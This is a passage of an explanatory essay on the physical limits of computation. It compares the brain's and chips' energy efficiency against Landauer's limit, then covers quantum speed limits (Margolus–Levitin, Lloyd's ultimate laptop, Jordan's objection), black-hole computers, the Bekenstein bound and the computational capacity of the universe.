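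Sandberg also tried to estimate how much information the brain loses, regardless of how much energy it uses. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf studied a simple mathematical model of a network of neurons, in which small differences between starting states grow or vanish over time. They found that the network lost about one bit per neuron for each spike. With 10^11 neurons and one spike per second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second. Erasing that much information at the Landauer limit takes 3 × 10^-10 watts, about 70 billion times less than the brain uses. The model leaves out most of what happens inside a neuron, so the true loss may be much larger.

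Other parts of biology come much closer to the limit. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Kempes and colleagues, which found that cells spend only about ten times the Landauer bound for each amino acid they add to a protein. So we can't infer how efficient the chemistry inside neurons could be from the energy they spend on signals. If that chemistry does a lot of the brain's computing, Laughlin's figures would not include it.

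### A claim that the brain is 79% efficient

Ma and Guo put the whole brain almost at the limit. They take their estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, assume that each operation erases two 64-bit numbers, and multiply by the energy per bit:

6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × 2.97 × 10^-21 = 2.37 watts

One paper estimates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. That is 1.26 times the minimum, which would make the brain 79% efficient. The paper treats this closeness as support for its model of the brain.

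The result does not support the estimate of 6.24 × 10^18, because Landauer's principle is equally consistent with every estimate below the ceiling. The result also depends entirely on that estimate, which assumes Planck-time precision. The other estimate of the brain, 86 petaflops to 1.72 exaflops, gives a minimum of 0.03 to 0.65 watts by the same formula, so the brain would use between 5 and 90 times the minimum. With Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s and 8-bit numbers, it would use more than 100,000 times the minimum.

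The figure of 128 erased bits per operation is also questionable. An operation on two 64-bit numbers leaves a 64-bit result, so an ideal circuit has to erase only 64 bits. Using 64 bits halves the minimum energy and raises the ratio from 1.26 to about 2.5.

Ma and Guo contrast the brain with modern computers, which they say use a billion times the minimum energy. But they seem to have counted bits differently for the two. Their figures for the supercomputer El Capitan imply 1.1 × 10^-11 joules per operation, which is 3.8 billion times the minimum for erasing one bit but 29 million times the minimum for erasing 128 bits. Their comparison therefore probably exaggerates the brain's advantage by a factor of about a hundred, even if their figure for the brain is right.

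### Computing without erasing

Since the limit applies only to erasure, a computer that erased nothing could in principle go below it. Such a computer needs gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. One example takes two bits, leaves the first unchanged and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying the gate again undoes the change. A similar three-bit gate is enough to build any logic circuit.

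A reversible computer can't erase its intermediate results, so they accumulate in memory. The standard remedy is to copy the final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its original state. This takes about twice as many steps, and techniques that save memory take more. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that the overhead was "not that bad", though there is some controversy about it.

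Speed is a bigger problem. Current chips waste energy by charging and discharging their circuits abruptly. Moving the same charge gradually wastes less. In a simple circuit, taking ten times as long wastes about a tenth as much energy. But a chip that ran ten times slower would need ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time, so the savings on electricity would have to cover the cost of the extra hardware.

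Errors set another limit, because a computer that corrects a bit flipped by noise must eventually discard the record of the error, which is an erasure. If one operation in a million goes wrong at random, the computer has to discard about 2 × 10^-5 bits per operation, which is still 50,000 times less than erasing one bit every time. Sandberg expects error correction to keep computing energy-intensive unless the machines are extremely slow and cold.

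Cooling a computer does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit if the heat is released at room temperature. At 3 kelvin, kT ln 2 is a hundredth of its value at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator that moves heat from 3 kelvin into a room at 300 kelvin needs at least 99 joules of work for every joule it removes. This brings the minimum total back to its value at 300 kelvin. A cold computer can use less than the room-temperature limit only if it can release its heat somewhere cold, such as deep space.

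### How far chips could still improve

Summit used about 6.8 × 10^-11 joules per 64-bit operation, or 2.4 × 10^10 times kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The number of bits erased per operation explains very little of this gap, since Summit's energy use would still be 370 million times the minimum if each operation erased 64 bits.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much of the gap engineers could close while still using CMOS, the kind of circuit in nearly all current chips. A CMOS circuit represents a bit by the charge on a transistor and loses most of the stored energy as heat when the bit changes.

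Part of the gap is unavoidable if the chip has to be reliable, because thermal noise can carry a particle over an energy barrier. For a barrier of n × kT ln 2, the chance is roughly 1 in 2^n each time. A barrier at the Landauer limit (n = 1) is useless because the bit would flip about half the time. A barrier ten times as high gives an error rate of about 1 in a thousand, and one a hundred times as high gives about 1 in 10^30. Ho and colleagues allow 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, or about 10 to 350 times the limit.

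They then estimated how many transistors switch in each operation. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during an operation, giving 30 switches at best. They allowed up to 3,000 to cover the extra circuitry a working processor needs. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it can do per clock tick, though many of them serve other purposes.

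Charging the wires between the chip's transistors also takes energy, which rises with the length of the wire and with the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues assume that wires could shrink from about 240 nanometres per transistor to between 12.5 and 190, and that the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. Leakage from idle transistors was small enough to ignore.

Drawing each of these quantities at random from its range many times gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five either way. Assuming that the energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the ceiling for 16-bit operations is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, or about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the rate cited for recent graphics processors, chips would take about 21 years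 to reach that ceiling.

The table compares these figures with the brain's. Its last column counts one erased bit per operation, so that every row uses the same assumption.

| System | Joules per operation | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, 64-bit, 2018 | 6.8 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^10 |
| El Capitan, 64-bit, 2026 | 1.6 × 10^-11 | 6 × 10^9 |
| H100, 16-bit peak | 7 × 10^-13 | 2 × 10^8 |
| CMOS ceiling, 16-bit | 3.4 × 10^-15 | 10^6 |
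| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit | 2.1 × 10^-16 | 7 × 10^4 |
| Brain, if it does 10^13 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-12 | 7 × 10^8 |
| Brain, if it does 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-14 | 7 × 10^6 |
| Brain, if it does 10^17 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-16 | 7 × 10^4 |

An H100 is 35 times less efficient than the brain if the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. At the ceiling for 4-bit operations, a chip could do 9 × 10^16 operations per second on 20 watts, which is near the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Four bits may not be enough, since Carlsmith guesses 8 for signals at synapses.

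The ceiling could be too high or too low by more than the stated uncertainty. Ho and colleagues take their wire lengths mainly from the arithmetic circuits. Fetching data from a separate memory chip now takes about 5 picojoules per bit, or 80 picojoules for a 16-bit number, more than 100 times what an H100 uses for an operation. A program that can't reuse its data would fall far short of the ceiling. However, Ho and colleagues also exclude reversible circuits, optical links and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might exceed it.

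### Would a machine brain need ten terawatts?

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that thinking machines were a long way off because of the energy they would need. He claimed that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total consumption. The brain uses about 10 watts, a trillion times less. Closing that gap requires 40 doublings of efficiency, which Krauss expected to take 120 years, at three years per doubling.

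Sandberg replied by working out what Krauss must have assumed about the brain. He put the average energy of an operation on the computers then in use at 25 nanojoules. At that rate, ten terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 10^22 on more efficient graphics processors. Both figures are higher than most estimates of the brain's processing rate. They would also mean that a graphics processor of the time had a hundred-billionth of the brain's processing power, which Sandberg found hard to believe because such chips could already transcribe speech fairly well.

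He also replaced Krauss's three years per doubling with 1.57, which would cut the 120 years to 63. But according to sources that Ho and colleagues cite, the doubling time was about 1.5 years only until 2000 and has since lengthened to 2.7 years. At that rate, 40 doublings take 108 years, which is closer to Krauss's figure.

The starting figure matters far more than the rate. At an H100's efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 700 watts, and 10^21 FLOP/s takes 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Ten terawatts would supply 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP/s, 14,000 times Carlsmith's upper figure. These numbers leave out cooling and the rest of the computer, which use too little power to account for the difference.

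Sandberg's main objection was that a machine doesn't have to use energy the way a brain does. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, during which the brain uses 72,000 joules. A computer does it in microseconds, and even a 700-watt chip that took a millisecond would use less than one joule. Sorting unusually favours the machine, because the brain didn't evolve to do it. The brain had hundreds of millions of years to become efficient at seeing and walking, so a machine may gain much less from using a different method for those tasks.

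## How quantum mechanics limits the speed of computation

Landauer's limit applies to the heat a computer gives off when it erases information, so a computer that erased nothing could avoid it. Quantum mechanics limits a computer's speed based on the energy it contains. A system with average energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter comes from this formula.

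We can treat each step of a computation as a change of physical state. If a bit of memory goes from 0 to 1, some measurement must be able to tell the new state from the old one with certainty. Physicists call such quantum states orthogonal. A quantum system moves gradually from one to the other, through states that partly overlap with both, and it needs energy to do this quickly.

### Bremermann's conjecture

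The mathematician Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He imagined a computer that represents bits as amounts of energy. If its mass is m, it has at most mc² of energy to use, where c is the speed of light. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time of at least h/ΔE. In a time t, the computer can therefore distinguish only energies that differ by h/t or more. It represents the most bits by dividing its energy into packets of that size, each either present or absent, which gives

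bits per second = mc² ÷ h = 1.36 × 10^50 per kilogram

Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. He wanted to show that even faster computers could never solve some problems by trying every possibility. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits, but chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. The conjecture doesn't help estimate the brain's computing power, because it allows a 1.4-kilogram brain about 2 × 10^50 bits per second, 28 orders of magnitude above the limit from Landauer's principle.

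Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown in 1961 that measuring energy precisely doesn't have to take a long time. According to Lloyd, the correct reading is that the spread in a system's energy limits how fast its state can change.

Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had published a limit of this kind in 1945. If t is the time a system takes to reach an orthogonal state, then

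t ≥ h/4ΔE

Here ΔE is the standard deviation of energy measurements on many identical copies of the system. A system with one definite energy has a ΔE of zero, so it never reaches an orthogonal state.

The Mandelstam–Tamm bound is a weak limit because a system can have a low average energy and a huge spread. Suppose measurements of a system's energy find a million joules one time in a million and zero otherwise. The average is one joule, but the standard deviation is about 1,000 joules. The bound therefore allows a computer with very little average energy to run arbitrarily fast.

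### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

*The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, proves in a few lines a speed limit that depends only on the average energy.

Any quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies. Let pₙ be the probability that a measurement finds the energy Eₙ, and count energies from the lowest one the system can have, so that none is negative. As time passes, the probabilities stay the same, but each part of the state has a phase, an angle that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the original one is

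S = Σ pₙ (cos xₙ − i sin xₙ), where xₙ = 2πEₙt/h

The overlap starts at 1 and is 0 when the states are orthogonal. For it to be 0, the sum of pₙ cos xₙ and the sum of pₙ sin xₙ must both be 0.

The proof then uses an inequality that holds for every x from zero upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Multiplying it by pₙ and adding up over all the energies gives

Σ pₙ cos xₙ ≥ 1 − 4Et/h − (2/π) Σ pₙ sin xₙ

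because the probabilities add up to 1 and the sum of pₙEₙ is the average energy E. When the states are orthogonal, both sums vanish. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, or

t ≥ h/4E

The two sides of the inequality are equal only at x = 0 and x = π. A system can therefore reach the limit only if measuring its energy gives 0 half the time and 2E the other half. Such a system alternates between two orthogonal states, like a bit flipping between 0 and 1. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the limit, including those whose state is partly random. A system can't reach the limit if randomness makes every measurement outcome possible.

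A useful computer has to do more than flip one bit back and forth. Margolus and Levitin found that a system repeating a long cycle of different states needs almost h/2E for each step, so its top speed is 2E/h, half the top speed for alternating between two states. They therefore allow about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule, while Lloyd's formula gives 6 × 10^33. Lloyd uses the higher rate because gates that only flip a bit or leave it alone are enough for any computation.

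### From one gate to a whole computer

Lloyd applied the theorem to each logic gate in a computer and added up the results. A gate with energy E₁ can do at most 4E₁/h operations per second, so all the gates together can do at most 4E/h, where E is their combined energy. Dividing that energy equally among a thousand gates makes each one a thousand times slower than a single gate with all of it, so the total is unchanged. Parallel computing therefore can't raise this maximum, though it can still help with some problems.

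The addition works because average energies add. Cao, Chen and Li point out in *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) that energy spreads generally don't. Suppose a computer has a million independent gates, each with one unit of average energy and one unit of spread. The average energies total a million units, but the combined spread is only 1,000, because independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Putting the combined spread into the Mandelstam–Tamm formula would give a rate a thousand times lower than the gates can achieve together.

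For one joule, Lloyd's formula gives

4 × 1 ÷ (6.63 × 10^-34) = 6 × 10^33 operations per second

One kilogram has an energy mc² of 8.9874 × 10^16 joules. Multiplying by 4 and dividing by h gives 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. This is exactly four times Bremermann's limit, so his answer was close even though his argument was faulty.

The energy in this formula is the energy the computer contains, not the energy it uses each second. Lloyd compares it to a loan, because a gate can take the energy from a battery and return it after the operation. One joule could support 6 × 10^33 operations per second for as long as it stayed in the computer. The brain's 20 watts is a rate of energy use, so it can't be put directly into the formula.

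The limit restricts a brain or a present-day computer very little. Suppose a machine does 10^21 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's upper figure for performing the brain's tasks, and each FLOP takes ten thousand elementary steps. The machine then needs at least 1.7 × 10^-9 joules in its gates.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd describes an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that reaches the limit. To use all its energy for computing, it would have to convert its matter into radiation, releasing as much energy as 21 million tons of TNT. Lloyd calculates that its contents would have a temperature of 587 million kelvin, and compares them to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang".

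Even if someone could control the laptop, correcting its errors would be difficult. Correcting an error means discarding information, which the laptop can do only by radiating it from its surface. At that temperature, it can radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. Since it does 5 × 10^50 operations per second, it overheats if more than about one operation in 10^10 goes wrong. It would also need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output and enough to replace all the laptop's energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd takes this as a sign that a real machine would have to run well below the limit.

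He also estimated how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute without exploding. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the normal electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second. The total is 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop. Summit's peak speed was about 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s per kilogram.

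### Why real computers are so far from the limit

Nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. But even the small amount used for computing would allow far higher speeds. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate the energy of one operation in a modern transistor at about 10^-16 joules. By Lloyd's formula, that energy allows up to 6 × 10^17 operations per second, over a hundred million times the clock speed of a typical processor.

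Computers have good reasons to use so much energy for each bit. Xue and Ratner explain in *Molecular Electronics* that a device in a large computer has to drive several others, restore weakened signals, and ignore disturbances from the devices it feeds. They say that only electrical relays, vacuum tubes and transistors have met all these requirements. Many other devices worked well in a laboratory but not in a large machine.

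Some quantum computers reach the speed limit if we count only the energy used for the operation. Lloyd's example is a computer that stores bits in the magnetic orientation of atomic nuclei. Flipping a nucleus takes a time of h/4E, where E is the energy of its interaction with a magnetic field. The machine is slow because E is tiny. If a flip takes ten microseconds, E is less than 2 × 10^-29 joules.

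Reilly and Lloyd also argue that the way to artificial general intelligence is to develop designs closer to biology rather than to scale up current systems. One of their reasons is that training a language model takes megawatts while a brain runs on about 20 watts, but this compares the power needed to train a model with that needed to run a brain. The quantum limit doesn't support their argument either, because it is so far above what either brains or chips achieve that it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

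A number of state changes is also hard to convert into an amount of useful computation. A FLOP takes many state changes, and some state changes compute nothing. For example, an atom at rest with a definite energy never changes state, but an observer moving past it sees it in one place after another, and each place is a new state. Margolus and Levitin exclude these changes by counting only those seen by someone moving with the system. Even by that count, a hot gas changes state constantly without computing anything useful. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a useful computer needs far more structure than a sequence of orthogonal states, so the limit doesn't show that anyone could build a computer that fast.

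### Jordan's objection

These are all reasons why a real computer would be slower than Lloyd's limit, but a computer may also be able to beat it. Lloyd assumes that every operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state, but *Complexity is Simple* (2017) notes that a quantum computer can use gates that each change the state only slightly. The limit on such gates is much weaker.

*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) goes further and describes computers whose energy sets no fixed limit on the number of gates per second. Jordan's design builds on one by the physicist Richard Feynman. Alongside its data, the computer has a row of clock bits, exactly one of which is 1. Each time the 1 moves forward a place, the next gate in the program acts on the data. The program has finished when the 1 reaches the end of the row.

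In a quantum computer, the 1 can be spread over many places, like a wave. If the wave were only one place wide, every move would take the computer to an orthogonal state, and the Margolus–Levitin theorem would limit the speed of every gate. Jordan instead makes the wave about as wide as the whole program. He adds a long run of gates that do nothing before the program, so that the wave doesn't start in the middle of it, and another run after the program for the wave to finish in.

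For a program with a million gates, the wave is about a million places wide, so moving it forward one place barely changes the computer's state. The computer passes through only about three orthogonal states from start to finish, however long the program is. No one can tell exactly when any one gate acts, but the uncertain times are all linked, so the gates always act in the right order.

A wider wave also has less energy. If the program has G gates, the wave's energy is proportional to 1/G², while the number of gates per second is proportional to 1/G. The number of gates per second per joule therefore grows without limit in proportion to G, so a program a thousand times longer runs a thousand times as many gates per second for each joule. In Jordan's worked example, the program has finished with a probability of at least 88% when someone measures the result.

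The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds, because reaching an orthogonal state takes at least h/4E. Lloyd's figure is no longer a limit on every possible computer, but it still applies to conventional digital ones, where each gate takes the machine to an orthogonal state. It therefore remains a fair comparison for Summit.

In the design above, Jordan's computer slows down as the program gets longer, and it beats the limit only because its energy falls even faster. He also describes a version that keeps a constant speed while its energy spread falls, although its average energy is not close to the minimum. Making either version arbitrarily fast on a fixed amount of energy would require stronger and stronger forces between its parts as programs got longer. Jordan doesn't know whether another design could avoid this, or whether a computer with so little energy could be protected from noise.

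He doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, and suggests that the limit may come from how closely bits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. If neighbouring bits are one atom apart, about 2 × 10^-10 metres, light takes 7 × 10^-19 seconds to cross the gap. Each bit could then interact with a neighbour at most 1.5 × 10^18 times per second. A kilogram of matter with 10^25 atoms could therefore perform about 10^43 operations per second. That is a thousand times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, but far below the speed Lloyd calculated for his ultimate laptop.

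### Gravity and black holes

According to Lloyd's formula, a computer's maximum speed increases with the energy it contains. If density stays the same, doubling a computer's width gives it eight times the mass and eight times the maximum speed. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) derives this kind of scaling with volume from the quantum limit. But gravity limits how much energy fits in a given space, so a computer that kept growing this way would eventually collapse into a black hole.

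In *Physical limits on information processing*, Hsu combined the Margolus–Levitin theorem with a conjecture by the physicist Kip Thorne that an object collapses into a black hole if its energy exceeds an amount proportional to its width. To avoid this, very large computers have to be less dense, so their maximum speed grows only in proportion to their width, or to the cube root of their volume.

This has no practical effect on computers of ordinary size. Under Hsu's formula, a one-litre computer could perform about 10^77 operations per second, but only if it contained roughly 10^26 kilograms, more than the mass of the Earth. A computer as dense as water would collapse only if it were roughly a billion kilometres across. Hsu also assumes that every operation leads to an orthogonal state. Jordan disputes this assumption and lists Hsu's paper among those that make it.

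In *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, Gorelik (2009) uses gravity to derive a speed limit for a single processor that does one operation at a time. A signal has to cross the processor during each operation, so a smaller processor can be faster. More mass also allows more speed, but a heavier processor has to be larger to avoid collapsing under its own gravity. The speed limit is highest at a mass of about 55 micrograms, which allows about 10^43 operations per second. Gorelik presents this as a replacement for Bremermann's limit. However, Bremermann counted all the bits moving through a machine, including those in parallel, and a machine with many processors could exceed 10^43 operations per second.

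Black holes themselves seem to reach Hsu's limit, and Lloyd considered using one as a computer by compressing his kilogram of matter to a radius of about 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. The black hole could do as many operations per second as the ultimate laptop, but it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after roughly 10^32 operations. In principle, someone could program it by choosing the matter that forms it and read the answer from the radiation it gives off as it evaporates. This would work only if the radiation preserves the information in that matter, as many physicists now think it does.

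Reilly and Lloyd calculate that half of a black hole's energy is available for computing, while the other half goes into random heat. Larger black holes can do more operations but take much longer to evaporate. One with the mass of the Sun would last 2 × 10^67 years. By their formula, a black hole could weigh at most about 300,000 tonnes to evaporate within 80 years. The radiation is completely random for the first half of the black hole's life, so the user would have to wait for results.

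Errors are probably the worst problem. The number of operations a black hole does in its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, but the information it can hold grows only with the square, so if it makes too many errors, it runs out of room to store them. For a one-kilogram black hole, fewer than about one operation in 10^15 can go wrong, and for one of 300,000 tonnes, fewer than about one in 10^32. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that correcting the errors of even a very small black hole appears physically intractable. Unscrambling the radiation to find the answer might also take an enormous amount of computation.

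## How much information matter can hold

Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre box could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. A more general limit, the Bekenstein bound, depends only on an object's size and energy. Both limits are far above what any brain or computer stores, but together with the quantum limit on speed they rule out some computations on any realistic machine.

### From entropy to bits

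A memory made of m switches has 2^m possible states, so an object with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Entropy counts the same states as k ln W, which gives

bits = maximum entropy ÷ (k ln 2)

This counts all the states the object could be in. A working memory is in only one of them at a time.

The arrangement with the most states is hot radiation, as in Lloyd's ultimate laptop. The energy in each litre of radiation depends only on its temperature, which is how Lloyd arrived at 587 million kelvin. Radiation with energy E at temperature T has an entropy of 4E/3T:

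4 × 8.99 × 10^16 ÷ (3 × 5.87 × 10^8) = 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin

Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd counted only photons. Including other light particles would raise the figure slightly, because the entropy grows with the fourth root of the number of particle types, so 10,000 times as many types would give only ten times as many bits.

Summit's 10 petabytes of memory come to about 2 × 10^11 bits per kilogram. Summit was therefore 20 orders of magnitude below the limit on memory, compared with 39 below the limit on speed. Lloyd also suspects that engineers will find the memory limit easier to approach. Such a large memory would still be slow to read. Reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits per second would take about 3,000 years.

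### The Bekenstein bound

In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein worried that black holes would allow violations of the second law of thermodynamics. If someone threw a box of hot gas into one, the gas's entropy would vanish from the outside world. He proposed that a black hole has its own entropy, proportional to the area of its horizon (the surface beyond which nothing can escape), so the total entropy need not fall.

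*Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Bousso, 2018) explains that the bound comes from a thought experiment that tries to reduce total entropy by dropping an object into a black hole. A black hole gains entropy when it gains energy, so the object must deliver as little energy as possible. To achieve this, the experimenter lowers the object slowly on a string, which extracts work on the way down, and releases it just above the horizon. But the centre of an object of radius R can get no closer to the horizon than R before its lower edge goes in.

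For an object with energy E and a much larger black hole of radius r, the calculation is

energy added to the black hole = E × R ÷ 2r

entropy gained per unit of energy = 4πkr ÷ ħc

entropy gained = 2πkRE ÷ ħc

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The black hole's radius cancels out, and so does the strength of gravity. For the total entropy not to fall, the object can't have had more entropy than the black hole gained. Dividing by k ln 2 turns this into a limit on information:

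I ≤ 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2)

A brain-sized object with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimetres has an energy mc² of 1.35 × 10^17 joules. The bound is then

2π × 0.067 × 1.35 × 10^17 ÷ (2.19 × 10^-26) = 2.6 × 10^42 bits

This limit is at least 26 orders of magnitude higher than the estimates of what synapses store. It is the maximum number of bits that a perfect description of the brain, down to the last particle, could need. We can't learn anything about memory in brains from it, because the formula uses only mass and size. Any 1.5-kilogram object of the same radius has the same limit.

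The bound is also loose for anything that isn't a black hole. Even if the brain's whole mass became radiation, Lloyd's method would give only 3 × 10^31 bits.

### The dispute and Casini's proof

Physicists debated the bound through the 1980s and 1990s. William Unruh and Robert Wald objected to the derivation, arguing that known quantum effects already protect the second law when someone lowers a box towards a black hole, so the law doesn't require a new limit on what the box contains.

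Other critics looked for counterexamples. Quantum fields in certain cavities have negative energy, which makes the bound negative, so even their zero entropy exceeds it. Bekenstein replied that E must include the cavity's walls, whose mass far outweighs the negative energy. Bousso thinks this risked making the bound trivial, since hardly any complete object comes close to it. Another challenge is that if there were enough types of photon, a single photon of unknown type could have arbitrarily high entropy without any more energy.

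It was also unclear what S, E and R meant. In quantum field theory, any region with a boundary has infinite entropy, even when empty, because the fields inside are correlated with those outside. Casini (2008) solved this in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* by subtracting the entropy of the same region when empty, leaving a finite difference, ΔS. He also replaced the product of R and E on the other side of the inequality with a single quantity, ΔK. In the simplest case, ΔK is proportional to the energy in the region, weighted by its distance from the boundary. For a small object at distance R, it comes to 2πRE/ħc, as in Bekenstein's formula.

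With entropy measured in units of k, the proof takes one line:

ΔK − ΔS = relative entropy ≥ 0

Relative entropy measures how easily an ideal experiment could distinguish the region's state from empty space. Mathematicians already knew that it is never negative. The extra photon types are no longer a problem because they also add to the entropy of empty space, which makes a single added photon harder to notice.

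The proof shows that Unruh and Wald were partly right. Casini concludes that his version adds no new physical constraint once quantum effects are included, and *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) attributes the bound to quantum mechanics and special relativity alone. His version also differs from a plain limit on storage because, according to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), both sides of the inequality can be negative. Casini and David Blanco have found a form that avoids this.

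Work on other versions of the limit continues. *Bounding relative entropy for non-unitary excitations in quantum field theory* (2026) cites a proof by Roberto Longo that relative entropy itself can't exceed 2πRE, in units where ħ and c are 1. *Relative entropy for $\lambda \phi^4$ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) derives the same limit more simply for one field.

Entropy isn't necessarily usable information, so Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested the bound on communication. In their model, a stationary sender transmits to an accelerating receiver, who detects the signal amid thermal noise. The rates for ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. The rate for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for identifying states, could exceed it unless the sender was restricted as well. Since the digital memories compared here store ordinary bits, the bound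 seems to limit how much information they can hold.

### Why a large memory has to work in parallel

A computer's energy limits its total number of operations per second, so a larger memory leaves fewer operations for each bit. Lloyd's laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on 2.13 × 10^31 bits, so each bit can flip about once every 4 × 10^-20 seconds. A signal moving at the speed of light takes 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the laptop's ten centimetres, and each bit can flip about eight billion times in that interval.

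The laptop can therefore use its full speed only on work that divides into many nearly independent parts. If every step needs a result from the far side of the machine, nearly all its capacity sits idle. The laptop's low tolerance for errors has the same cause, because information about an error has to travel to the surface to leave.

Compressing the kilogram shortens the distance a signal must travel but also reduces the memory. If compressed far enough, the kilogram becomes a black hole.

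| One kilogram as | Bits | Seconds between flips of a bit | Seconds for a signal to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one litre, one bit per nucleus | 10^25 | 10^-15 | 3 × 10^-10 |
| Radiation, one litre | 2 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^-20 | 3 × 10^-10 |
| Black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^-35 | 2 × 10^-35 |

A signal can travel around the black hole's horizon to the opposite side in less time than a bit takes to flip. Every bit can therefore affect every other bit between one step and the next, so the whole device acts as a single serial processor. It has the most memory the Bekenstein bound allows for its mass and radius, but that is only 4.8 petabytes, less than half of what Summit had.

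Ordinary computers face the same trade-off at much lower speeds. Light travels about 20 centimetres during one tick of a Summit GPU's clock, so even with perfect wiring, nodes at opposite ends of the machine could not have exchanged signals within a single tick.

### The universe as a computer

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies the same limits to everything within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. If the universe has density ρ and age t, then, leaving out small numerical factors,

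energy in range ≈ ρc² × (ct)³

operations per second ≈ energy ÷ ħ

operations so far ≈ ρc⁵t⁴ ÷ ħ

With a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, this comes to 2 × 10^119, which Lloyd rounds to 10^120. He also derives a shorter formula by assuming that the universe has just enough energy to keep expanding forever. This formula, (t ÷ t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time, gives 3 × 10^121, so the exponent is uncertain by one or two.

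Cao and colleagues repeated the calculation with the universe's expansion included and got the same order of magnitude as the shorter formula. Their total is a third higher for a universe filled with radiation than for one filled with matter, and their method fails for a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space.

To estimate memory capacity, Lloyd again imagines turning all the matter into radiation. The number of bits is then roughly the number of operations raised to the power of three quarters, or 10^90.

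Gravity might also store information, but nobody has a complete quantum theory of it, so Lloyd uses a limit based on surface area. Hsu (2007), in *Information, information processing and gravity*, explains this limit by imagining a heavy shell of matter that falls onto an object and turns them both into a black hole. Since entropy can't decrease, the object had no more entropy than the black hole, whose entropy depends only on its area. Including gravity in this way raises the estimate of the universe's memory to about 10^120 bits.

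Hsu calls such limits "incredibly weak" in practice. A brain-sized region could hold 8 × 10^67 bits, but only if it contained more than seven times the mass of the Earth.

Lloyd interprets the universe's 10^120 operations and 10^90 bits in three ways. First, they are an upper limit on the computing that all the matter in the universe could have done so far. Second, they are the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly, particle by particle. He considers these two interpretations uncontroversial. The third is that the universe has performed 10^120 operations, which is true only if every small change in a physical system counts as an operation, and in that case most of what the universe computes is its own motion.

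For comparison, Lloyd generously estimated that all the world's computers had performed no more than about 10^31 elementary operations in the two years before he wrote.

### Searches that no computer could finish

The first reading rules out some computations. Suppose a lock opens only when 1,000 on-off switches are set to the right combination, and there are no clues and no way to tell whether a wrong guess was close. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, combinations. Even if testing each one took a single operation, testing them all would take 10^181 times as many operations as the universe could have performed.

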